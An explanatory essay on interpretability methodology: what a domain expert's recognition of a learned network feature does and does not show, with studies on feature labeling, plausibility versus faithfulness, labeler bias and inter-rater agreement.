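# What a Domain Expert Recognizing a Learned Feature Proves About the Model

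## What does an expert recognize, and what could that show?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic automatically, so nobody specifies what the numbers in the middle stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. In one common method, they pick a part of the network, collect the inputs that make it most active, and show them to a specialist such as a pathologist, a radiologist or a linguist. Often the specialist recognizes a type of tissue, a sign of disease or a grammatical construction. This recognition could support at least five different conclusions about the network, and some of them could be true while others are false.

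### What a feature is

A feature is a unit, a direction or a dictionary element in a network whose activity researchers can measure and label. A unit is a single neuron or, in an image network, a convolutional channel, which is one small detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. A direction combines many units. Its activity is the weighted sum d·x, where x is the list of activations in a layer and d is a list of weights of the same length.

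Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons represented attributes such as red or vertical edge. That mapping came into doubt in larger networks, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, and many researchers now suspect that networks represent each feature as a direction across many neurons, almost at right angles to the directions for other features. Williams and colleagues also point out that people use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Here, "feature" always means the thing inside the network, and "pattern" means the thing in the input.

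Useful directions are hard to guess, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find them. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) uses a typical SAE. A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on tissue images for reuse in many tasks. It turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers x, the embedding. The SAE computes z = TopK(W(x − b) + c), where TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, and then reconstructs the embedding as x̂ = Dz + b. Training adjusts the SAE to bring x̂ close to x. Because only a few entries of z are nonzero, 64 per patch on average in that benchmark, each column of D tends to represent a recurring component of the embeddings. The matching entry of z, called a feature, measures how much of that component the patch contains.

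An SAE usually has far more features than its input has numbers. The SAE behind a tool called Histoscope takes in 1,024 numbers per patch and has 49,152 features, of which 250 are active at a time, according to mnhcorp's model page, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*.

### From activation to label

Researchers show experts three kinds of material. Top-activating examples are the real inputs on which a feature is most active. Synthetic images are pictures that a program generates or adjusts to activate the feature. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that some method scores as important, usually to the model's output rather than to any one feature. The map shows where those parts are but not which of their properties matter, so a bright patch over a gland could reflect the gland's shape, its nuclei or the color of the stain.

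Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, used both real and synthetic images, and their procedure shows how a feature gets a name. They cut slides from 32 cancer types into more than 120 million patches, ran the patches through a foundation model called Virchow2, and trained an SAE that keeps 30 active features per patch. Those 30 values recovered over 80% of the variance in the embeddings. For each feature they studied, they worked with pathologists to examine the patches that activated it most. Some sets of patches were easy to interpret, such as those showing dense sheets of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell).

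In other cases, the top examples had too much in common to reveal which shared property mattered. So the team raised the activity of one feature, held the others fixed, and had an image generator draw the tissue corresponding to the altered embedding. The pathologists could see one thing change across the series of images and name it. One label from this work is "tumor in cribriform pattern". The published atlas uses it for more than one entry, so a label need not identify a single feature. None of the steps from activation to gallery to words involves a diagnosis or any other output of a clinical model.

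Sometimes no human takes part in interpreting the features. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, describe manual interpretation of images as a bottleneck and automate it with models that link images and text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), an AI model, MedGemma 27B, wrote each label after seeing five dissimilar images from the feature's top twenty, along with details such as the body part. Such a label records an AI model's interpretation of the images, without any expert having recognized the feature.

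### Five claims about one feature

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands, in Gleason patterns from 3 to 5. Pattern 4 includes cribriform glands, in which tumor cells form a sheet with several round holes, like a sieve. Suppose a pathologist looks at the top-activating examples of some feature in a grading model and says "cribriform glands".

The pattern claim is that the examples share a pattern that can be named. Recognition supports this directly, especially if the expert works blind and a colleague gives the same answer. In the study that introduced the Histoscope software, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists judge panels of images without knowing how the software had rated them. The pathologists found a single concept in 82% of the panels. They did so even for 32 of the 38 features that the software had marked as mixed, mostly because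 the pattern was real but cut across the diagnostic classes the software relied on.

The response claim is stronger because it requires the feature to be active when cribriform glands are present and inactive when they are absent. A gallery of top-activating examples shows only the images where the feature is most active, so it would look just as good if the feature were also moderately active on ordinary glands or inactive on most cribriform ones. To test the claim, someone has to label images chosen without regard to the feature's activity. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, ran such a test on biopsies from a hospital whose data they had not used in training. They summed the activity of 24 cribriform features and found that a patch with cribriform glands scored higher than one without 85% of the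 time, where guessing gives 50%. When they compared only patches showing pattern 4, the figure fell to 79%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 96%.

Those 24 features were named by a different method from the imaginary pathologist's. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained the SAE further on outlines drawn by panels of three pathologists, and selected the features that best predicted the cribriform outlines. The scores therefore illustrate a response test, but they don't show how often a label would pass one if an expert had chosen it after glancing at a gallery.

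The learning claim is that the feature exists because of the model's training, and not because of the data or the analysis tool alone. Cribriform glands look like a sheet with holes, a distinctive texture that might leave some trace after almost any processing of the image. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network has learned a concept only if no equally simple function could read that concept straight from the raw input. They also suggest replacing the trained layers with a random function and looking for the concept there. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their analysis seven times, three of them with freshly trained SAEs, and got nearly identical accuracy for cribriform glands. But they used the same foundation model throughout, so the result shows that the finding is stable, not that the model's training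 produced the feature.

The use claim is that the model's output depends on the feature in the way the label suggests, so that more cribriform activity makes a pattern 4 call more likely. Testing this requires interfering with the model, for instance by ablation. When Zafeiriou and colleagues set the 24 features to zero, the number of pattern 4 calls fell by 32%.

The last claim, the world claim, is that the pattern is real and matters outside the model. The evidence for cribriform glands is good, since earlier studies of patients linked them to metastasis and death from the disease. Those studies didn't involve a neural network, so the evidence would be just as good if the feature had no effect on the model. A feature can also have a strong effect on a model without meaning anything medically. Kim and colleagues found five features that correspond to folds in the tissue, which a pathologist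 would also recognize but which are an accident of slide preparation.

### Convincing and accurate

Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions have argued over a similar gap for years, usually in terms taken from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model does to reach its output. (Kim and colleagues also report the "fidelity" of their features, but they mean how well the features rebuild the embeddings.) An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible explanations of a model's decisions whether or not they match what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend,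 reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it describes how the model reached the prediction.

An explanation can measurably help users without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its explanation. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because highlighted punctuation signals an error, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer.

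Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who already knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation. This rule needs a small qualification for feature labels. A response test depends on judgments such as whether an image contains cribriform glands, and a pathologist is the right person to make them. But a pathologist cannot tell from the image whether the grading model used those glands. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees.

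They build on Herman (2017), who in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* separated descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user. Herman worries about having people grade explanations, because users understand and trust a model better when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, explanations that share the mistake get better grades. Researchers then publish the methods that scored well, and others copy them. Herman reports no experiment to support this argument. The same concern applies to features. A team that keeps only the features its pathologists recognize will end up with a catalog of what pathologists already know, even if the network contains other features.

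### Should plausibility count at all?

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, recommend that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimize explanation methods. They cite a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Their central objection is that an explanation should be checked against the model's decision process, not against the reasons a human expert would give, because people and machines may reach the same verdict by different means.

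Choosing the explanation method that experts find most convincing does harm when the model is wrong. A fixed model makes as many errors as before, but the explanations for them look better. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer misleading. Among 16 methods for explaining a model that grades brain tumors from MRI scans, those with more plausible saliency maps also produced more misleading explanations. Part of that correlation follows from the definition, because an explanation has to be plausible to count as misleading.

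Their evidence on doctors is more informative. In an earlier study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded tumors on 25 scans, first alone and then with the model's answer and a saliency map. They also rated from 0 to 10 how well the map matched their own clinical judgment. The ratings averaged 6.45 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. Agreement is a rough measure of persuasion, since many surgeons will have already held the same opinion. Still, the difference is large and fits the idea that a familiar-looking explanation makes people accept the answer that comes with it.

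Such acceptance helps only if plausible explanations come with correct answers more often than with wrong ones. Suppose they do not. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and the doctor adopts the model's answer in 70% of cases, regardless of who is right, then the doctor's final answers will be right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of cases. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. Jin and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect.

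They also show with a causal diagram that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is given, so an expert's approval adds no information about faithfulness for someone who already has the full explanation. Across many explanations, though, the plausible ones could still be faithful more often, and experiments would be needed to find out whether they are.

Those who defend plausibility start from the idea that explanations are meant to be understood. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, treats persuasiveness to users as a legitimate goal and argues that measuring it with real users shows whether an explanation is useful in practice. It concedes that human annotation works best on uncontentious tasks, such as finding objects in photographs, and less well on complicated ones, where groups of users disagree.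 Herman also accepts that understanding matters but proposes to address it second, for example by fitting an accurate decision tree 40 levels deep and only then pruning it to the 10 levels a person can follow.

Jin and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that familiar features help people understand, but are not the only thing that does. Suppose a model identifies a bee by the flower it sits on. A map highlighting the flower, with a caption explaining that the model relied on it, shows an implausible way to recognize bees but makes clear what the model did. They would also still use implausibility to flag possible errors, provided that someone has first shown that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct answers.

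For features, the defense is right about communication. A hospital cannot audit a model through 49,152 unnamed numbers, and only someone who knows cribriform glands can name the one that corresponds to them. People need a readable label to discuss whether the model uses a feature, but the label is not evidence that it does.

### A concept that nothing uses

Li and colleagues give a minimal example of how a network's representation can contain a readable concept that the later layers don't use. They split the network into the layers before the point of inspection, f₁, and the layers after it, f₂. The representation between them has two parts, Z₁, which contains the concept, and Z₂, which is the only input to f₂.

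Suppose f₁ computes two values from 0 to 1 for every patch of prostate tissue. z₁ is the share of the patch that cribriform glands cover, and z₂ is the darkness of the cell nuclei. Suppose also that f₂ returns "pattern 4" whenever z₂ is above 0.5. It then returns "pattern 4" for a patch with z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0.8, but not for one with z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0.2, although cribriform glands cover the same share of both. A pathologist who sees the patches with the highest z₁ will immediately and correctly recognize cribriform glands. The pattern claim and the response claim are true of z₁, the world claim is true of cribriform glands, and the learning claim may also be true. But the use claim is false, because z₁ appears nowhere in f₂. Setting z₁ to zero in the first patch would leave the verdict at pattern 4.

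Suppose that in this hospital's slides cribriform glands nearly always have dark nuclei. Then z₁ is high almost every time the network returns pattern 4, which seems to give the pathologist a second reason to believe that the network relies on cribriform glands. Looking at ordinary slides will not correct this impression, because they rarely contain one property without the other. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the link between concept and output on internal states that no real input produces, which here means changing z₁ while holding z₂ fixed.

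They think the problem could easily arise in practice. A large representation contains so many directions that one is likely to match some simple fact about the world, even if the later layers never use it. The problem can also arise with foundation models, because one embedding serves many tasks. A Gleason grader trained on this embedding may give the cribriform direction a large weight, while a detector of tissue folds may give it none. The feature has the same top-activating examples and the same correct label in both systems, but only the grader uses it.

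## How do labels get attached, and what can bias them?

A person or an AI model adds a feature's name, such as "cribriform glands", after training. The labeler usually chooses a feature, views its top-activating examples, proposes a name for what they have in common, and looks for support for that name. The labeler can make a mistake at any step, and a wrong label looks no different from a correct one.

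### Four steps to a label

The choice of which features to inspect matters because nobody can inspect them all. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that an SAE for a language model typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and that earlier studies often inspected only about a hundred by hand. The share of those hundred with good labels is a fair estimate for the rest if researchers draw them at random, but not if they pick the most striking ones.

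When viewing examples, researchers usually see only those that activate a feature most strongly. *Curve Detectors*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, instead classified images at many levels of activation. Images that activated the curve units weakly tended to show edges and angles, which are closely related to curves, so the label still fit at weaker activations. Kim, Lee and colleagues similarly draw five examples from each quarter of a feature's activation range.

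Then someone has to name the feature, and several names may fit. Suppose the top examples for a feature in a language model are "coffee", "coffee shop" and "coffeehouse". The name "coffee" fits all three, but so does "words that begin with coff". Most readers will think of the first name because they read for meaning. To choose between the two, someone has to test an input that fits only one of them, such as "espresso" or "coffin", because more examples like the first three would fit both.

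People seldom look for such inputs. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out, and give more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, someone who has "coffee" in mind as a label tries sentences about coffee and finds the feature active on them, so the label seems to have passed a test. Vague labels make this worse. Almost any example can be read as fitting "important experiences", so hardly any can count against it.

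### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of how a single dataset can bias labels. It examines neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

The researchers tested neuron 221 on three sets of text without changing the model. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a sensible label. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones had characters pulling a document out of a briefcase, a business card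 out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

They also checked whether readers were seeing patterns everywhere. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but for only 4 of 29 random sets, so the top-activating sentences did have something in common. A single reader would have been much less reliable, because at least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets.

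Bolukbasi and colleagues also collected the top sentences for a third group, 33 random directions through the same layer, each an arbitrary mixture of its neurons. Both annotators found a pattern for 27 of them. Random directions therefore looked as meaningful as neurons, and readers could not tell the two apart by whether they recognized a pattern.

Much of this comes from how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ones farthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so distinctly that a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from the numbers BERT produces for it. The pattern comes from whichever cluster happens to lie at the edge of that region. To see how far such patterns carry over, the team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's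 activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia datasets, but only 7.4% of pairs showed it in both.

In the terms used for cribriform glands, the pattern claim was true of neuron 221 for three different patterns, but the response claim would have failed for each label once someone changed the dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. A pathologist who names a feature from prostate slides would also need to look at slides of any other organs the network will process.

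### Testing the words

A label can fail even on the dataset that produced it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) developed a way to measure this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested labels written by GPT-4 rather than by human experts. Researchers at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and then to predict each neuron's activity from its label alone. Each label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection.

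A label can be treated as a claim that the neuron is active on all the strings the label covers and on no others. The claim is wrong if the neuron is inactive on a string the label covers (a false positive) or active on a string outside it (a false negative). One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but inactive on "Thursday". Another, labeled as detecting four-digit years, was active on "1959" and inside the word "revamp" but inactive on "2003".

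Two numbers summarize the errors:

- precision = covered strings that activate the neuron ÷ all covered strings tested
- recall = covered strings that activate the neuron ÷ all activating strings tested

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the strings that their labels covered, and about half of the strings that activated them fell outside the labels. GPT-3.5 proposed the test words and judged which activating strings the label covered. Huang and colleagues checked these choices by hand and found more than 95% of the test sentences valid. Labels paired with neurons at random scored zero, so the real labels were informative. But the GPT-4 score did not predict which of the 300 labels were better, as its correlation with the combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1.

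Labels with such high scores could be wrong so often because GPT-4 computed each score on only ten text samples, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. A neuron that is active only on "2000" might be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can affect the score only if one of the five random samples contains "2001". If a fraction p of all samples contain it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. When p is one in a thousand, the error goes undetected 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues caught such errors because they drew test strings from the label, so half of the tests for this label would contain "2001".

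Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal effect that the labels implied. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it takes for a different year should make the model complete the prompt for that other year. They found little or no such effect. Each neuron is a small part of the model, so the year could be spread over many neurons, but labeling one neuron as the place where the model stores the year would still be wrong.

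Both studies concern single neurons in small, old models, and SAEs came into use partly to provide cleaner units than neurons. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) found the same kinds of error in SAE features from Llama 3.1, a more recent model with 8 billion parameters. An AI model, o4-mini, wrote these labels too. A feature labeled "references to coffee" activated on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin", which also suggests that the feature tracked the letters "coff". A feature labeled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts activated on "morsel" and "morals". In ordinary English text, words that begin with "coff" are mostly about coffee, so a labeler who reads only a handful of samples will probably not see a counterexample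 like "coffin".

Other labels were too loose or described only the feature's strongest activations. The label "References to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" belonged to a feature that was active on the word "exposure" in any context, including a sentence about camera settings. A reader of the label would expect a feature about danger and personal growth, but this one seems to detect a single word. A feature labeled as mentions of climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. Its strongest activations may well come from texts about the climate, but a reader can learn almost nothing from that about when the feature is active. A third feature, labeled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself and active on "cup of poison".

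Labels can also imply distinctions that the features don't show. One layer contained five features with slightly different coffee labels, such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten words to suit each label and measured all five features on all the words. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been most active on its own ten words, but no such pattern appeared. Conversely, three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently.

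Many labels held up. A feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and it was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Features for sadness and regret, for "would have" constructions and for lists also matched their names. The study shows that the good labels and the bad ones read equally well. Ronge and colleagues picked cases to illustrate their points rather than drawing a random sample, so how common the failures are remains unknown from this study.

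### What readers bring with them

A careful human might have noticed "coff", though one of the three interpretability researchers who tried the DECODE software remarked that surface patterns in a text are easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. Human readers are also prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion they hear.

DECODE helps researchers check AI-written labels. For each feature, it shows twenty examples, labels from three AI models, and the phrases those models agree on. Kim, Lee and colleagues asked three researchers to diagnose 16,384 features from the language model Gemma 2. Two looked at the examples first and formed their own idea of the feature, while the third read the suggested phrases first. For one feature, the suggested phrase was "missing". The third researcher searched the examples for that word, found few matches and marked the label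 as faulty. The researcher later noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict. This researcher reversed two more judgments in the same way, and Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute all three initial judgments to anchoring.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one person and three features, with no comparison group. It is also unclear which of the two verdicts the suggested word distorted. It may have made the researcher search too literally at first, or made "citation omitted" look like a match later. Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend that software show the examples before any suggestion, which takes little effort and would help in either case.

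They also found that comparing two features can expose a problem that people would miss by looking at each one alone. One of the researchers compared a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with another that was active on "state". Both labels were accurate, but the comparison showed that the first feature covered words with "sta" except for "state". That exception makes no sense as a concept, and nobody could have spotted it from the feature's top examples. Such splits were rare. The three researchers found 57, 18 and 42 affected features out of 16,384.

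In DECODE, automatic scoring was more lenient than human judgment. On a reference set of 233 features, a rule based only on automatic scores approved the labels of 58% of the features that had no coherent pattern, and it identified only 10% of them as incoherent. The researchers identified between 67% and 87%, counting both the features they judged by hand and those judged by a classifier that imitated them. One of the researchers had settled the reference answers after consulting an AI model's reasoning, so the answers are a careful opinion rather than ground truth. Even so, a person looking at the examples seems to detect incoherence that the scores miss.

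Larger studies of trust have shown people an explanation of one prediction instead of a label for a feature. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four ways of explaining an image classifier's decisions on 950 people recruited online, 50 for each of 19 studies. Most of the tasks involved identifying bird species, and the participants were not bird experts. When people saw one prediction with its explanation, they judged between 53.6% and 67.2% of the wrong bird predictions correct. With the most popular method, a saliency map called GradCAM, they accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps barely helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

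Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though some of it may be a simpler habit of saying yes. Their design can't separate the two, because participants had no species names and a group without explanations would have had nothing to judge. Their second task is a useful remedy for either problem. It showed people four predictions with four explanations for the same image and asked which was correct, so nobody could just agree. With GradCAM, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. A labeling study could use this format by asking an expert to match a label to one of four galleries.

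Some of the models in HIVE explained a decision by pairing a patch of the image with a similar patch from their training images. For one of these models, ProtoTree, participants' ratings of how similar the patches were had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's own similarity scores. This matters for labels because people may see no likeness between patches that a network scores as similar, or may see a different likeness from the one it computed.

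In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) compared 22 doctors with 22 computer science students and found that expertise can make people more susceptible to these biases. Participants decided whether to recommend a model that distinguishes pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They saw a saliency map that marked either the medically relevant area or an irrelevant one, along with a score from 0 to 1, explained to them beforehand, for how faithful the map was to the model. Han and colleagues had invented both the maps and the scores, and set the scores around 0.05 or 0.95.

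Almost nothing can be learned about the model from a map with a score of 0.05, wherever it points. The doctors still based their ratings mostly on where the map pointed. On a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it), a medically sensible map raised their rating by 1.81 points when it was faithful and by 1.11 points when it was not. Faithfulness raised the rating by 0.82 points for sensible maps and by 0.11 points for the others. The 0.82-point effect narrowly missed significance after correction for the study's 36 tests. One doctor explained that what the heat map showed mattered more than any score. The same pattern appeared when students served as the experts after a short lesson on telling male from female monarch butterflies.

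Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople rely on faithfulness instead, but on the X-rays, the students' ratings hardly depended on either property. The result for experts is better supported, although only 17 doctors remained in the X-ray analysis after the team excluded those who had misread any of the images. It is also more worrying for feature labels, because these doctors were shown a number indicating that they should disregard the map, while a pathologist looking at a gallery of patches has no such number.

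### Better tools or more generous readers?

In most of the errors described so far, people or AI models see a meaning that a feature does not have. Researchers can also miss a meaning that is there, and Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they did so for years. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. Before that, he started the project at OpenAI whose GPT-4 labels Huang and colleagues later tested.

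Cammarata's main example is a unit in InceptionV1 that is active on both cats and cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the traditional interpretation, which is that the unit is active on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and that these have nothing relevant in common as far as anyone could tell. Researchers called such units polysemantic (having several unrelated meanings), and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons for lack of space. Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

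Cammarata makes the same case for language models. In 2023 the OpenAI project rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools. For example, one neuron was active on text about the Titanic and on passages that seemed unrelated, but in many of those passages the next word was "boat". The tool did not reveal this pattern because it analyzed only the preceding words.

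Sometimes the person labeling a feature lacks the right concept for it. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical feature that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics sees that it becomes more active when things get warmer, and also when two gases mix, and concludes that it has two unrelated meanings, where a physicist would see one. This is a good reason to show features to specialists, and doing so doesn't require lower standards.

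But a rise from 1.7% to 90% could also come from lower standards. Cammarata acknowledges that his figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what one counts as "one thing". He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. He regards this as one meaning that grew offshoots, but a stricter reader could count two or three. The two percentages also come from different models, tools and criteria, so the difference between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

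Other researchers were divided, according to the same news summary. Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote the study by Huang and colleagues, called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

Precision and recall can help distinguish the explanations. A more generous reader widens the label until it covers everything that activates the feature. This raises recall but lowers precision, because the wider label also covers many inputs on which the feature is inactive. With a better tool, a researcher can find a label that raises recall without lowering precision. Suppose the hundred images that most strongly activate the cat-and-car unit show fifty cats and fifty cars. On these images, the label "cats" has a recall of 50%, and "V shapes" has 100%. A researcher could then test the unit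 on two hundred pictures of V shapes without cats or cars, such as shirt collars, open books and valleys. If the unit is active on 160 of them, Cammarata has found what the earlier researchers missed. If it is active on only ten, "V shape" is just loose enough to cover both cats and cars, and the old interpretation was closer. The new label would also have to account for the cat legs.

Goodfire has published tests that partly do this. In Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and an AI judge used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is easy, because random passages rarely mention coffins, so the label "coffee" would pass it for the "coff" feature too. The agents also wrote new text that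 activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which they could not have done with very vague descriptions. However, a text full of the word "coffee" would also strongly activate the "coff" feature. In the most demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity that an AI model had simulated, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only in the range where the neuron was strongly active.

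Tigges and colleagues answer the complaint that labels describe only peak activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. If weak activations hardly affect the output, a label for the strong ones covers most of what matters. They tested only one model, however. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and found that some need many more of their neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of them on each token, or about 286,000.

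Labels still depend on the dataset, the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's labels are based on and suggests testing them on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead interpret a neuron by what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 pushes the model towards the word "John", both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password cracker called John the Ripper. An automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention "John". Someone who saw only those inputs could easily call the neuron polysemantic, even though its outputs obviously have something in common. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added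 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their method is a real improvement because it adds evidence that earlier readers did not have.

The matching method can also make labels look more accurate than they are. When Huang and colleagues matched each label to a fitted combination of 16 neurons instead of a single neuron, the combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.56 to 0.73. But 16 randomly chosen neurons, fitted in the same way, reached 0.69, so most of the gain did not depend on which neurons were used. Random controls can also reveal leniency in human readers. If people label neurons and random directions without knowing which is which, greater leniency will raise the success rate for both, while a tool that reveals something about neurons should raise it mainly for the neurons. An untrained network can serve as another control, because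 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to reports of plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights.

The cleanest comparison would give the same readers the same neurons and the same written criterion, once with 2023 tools and once with 2026 tools. *LLMs are not already clean* announces a labeling study that will test the 90% figure, but no results have been published yet.

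## Does agreement among experts make the case stronger?

A single reader often sees a pattern that nobody else sees, as happened with the random sentences in the BERT experiment. Checking with a second expert rules out many of these patterns, so agreement makes the pattern claim more secure. It strengthens the other claims much less. In the same experiment, both annotators also found patterns for most of the random directions, so their agreement was not evidence that a direction had any special role in the model.

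### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, because a raw percentage looks impressive whenever one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each rater gave each answer as often as before, but at random. The score is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

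*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that two pathologists judged whether a certain pattern was widespread in each of 258 colon cancers. They agreed on 90% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.69. These figures imply that chance agreement was (0.90 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 68%. Two people who each called a random fifth of the cases widespread would agree that often on average, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. The pathologists' agreement was therefore 22 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32.

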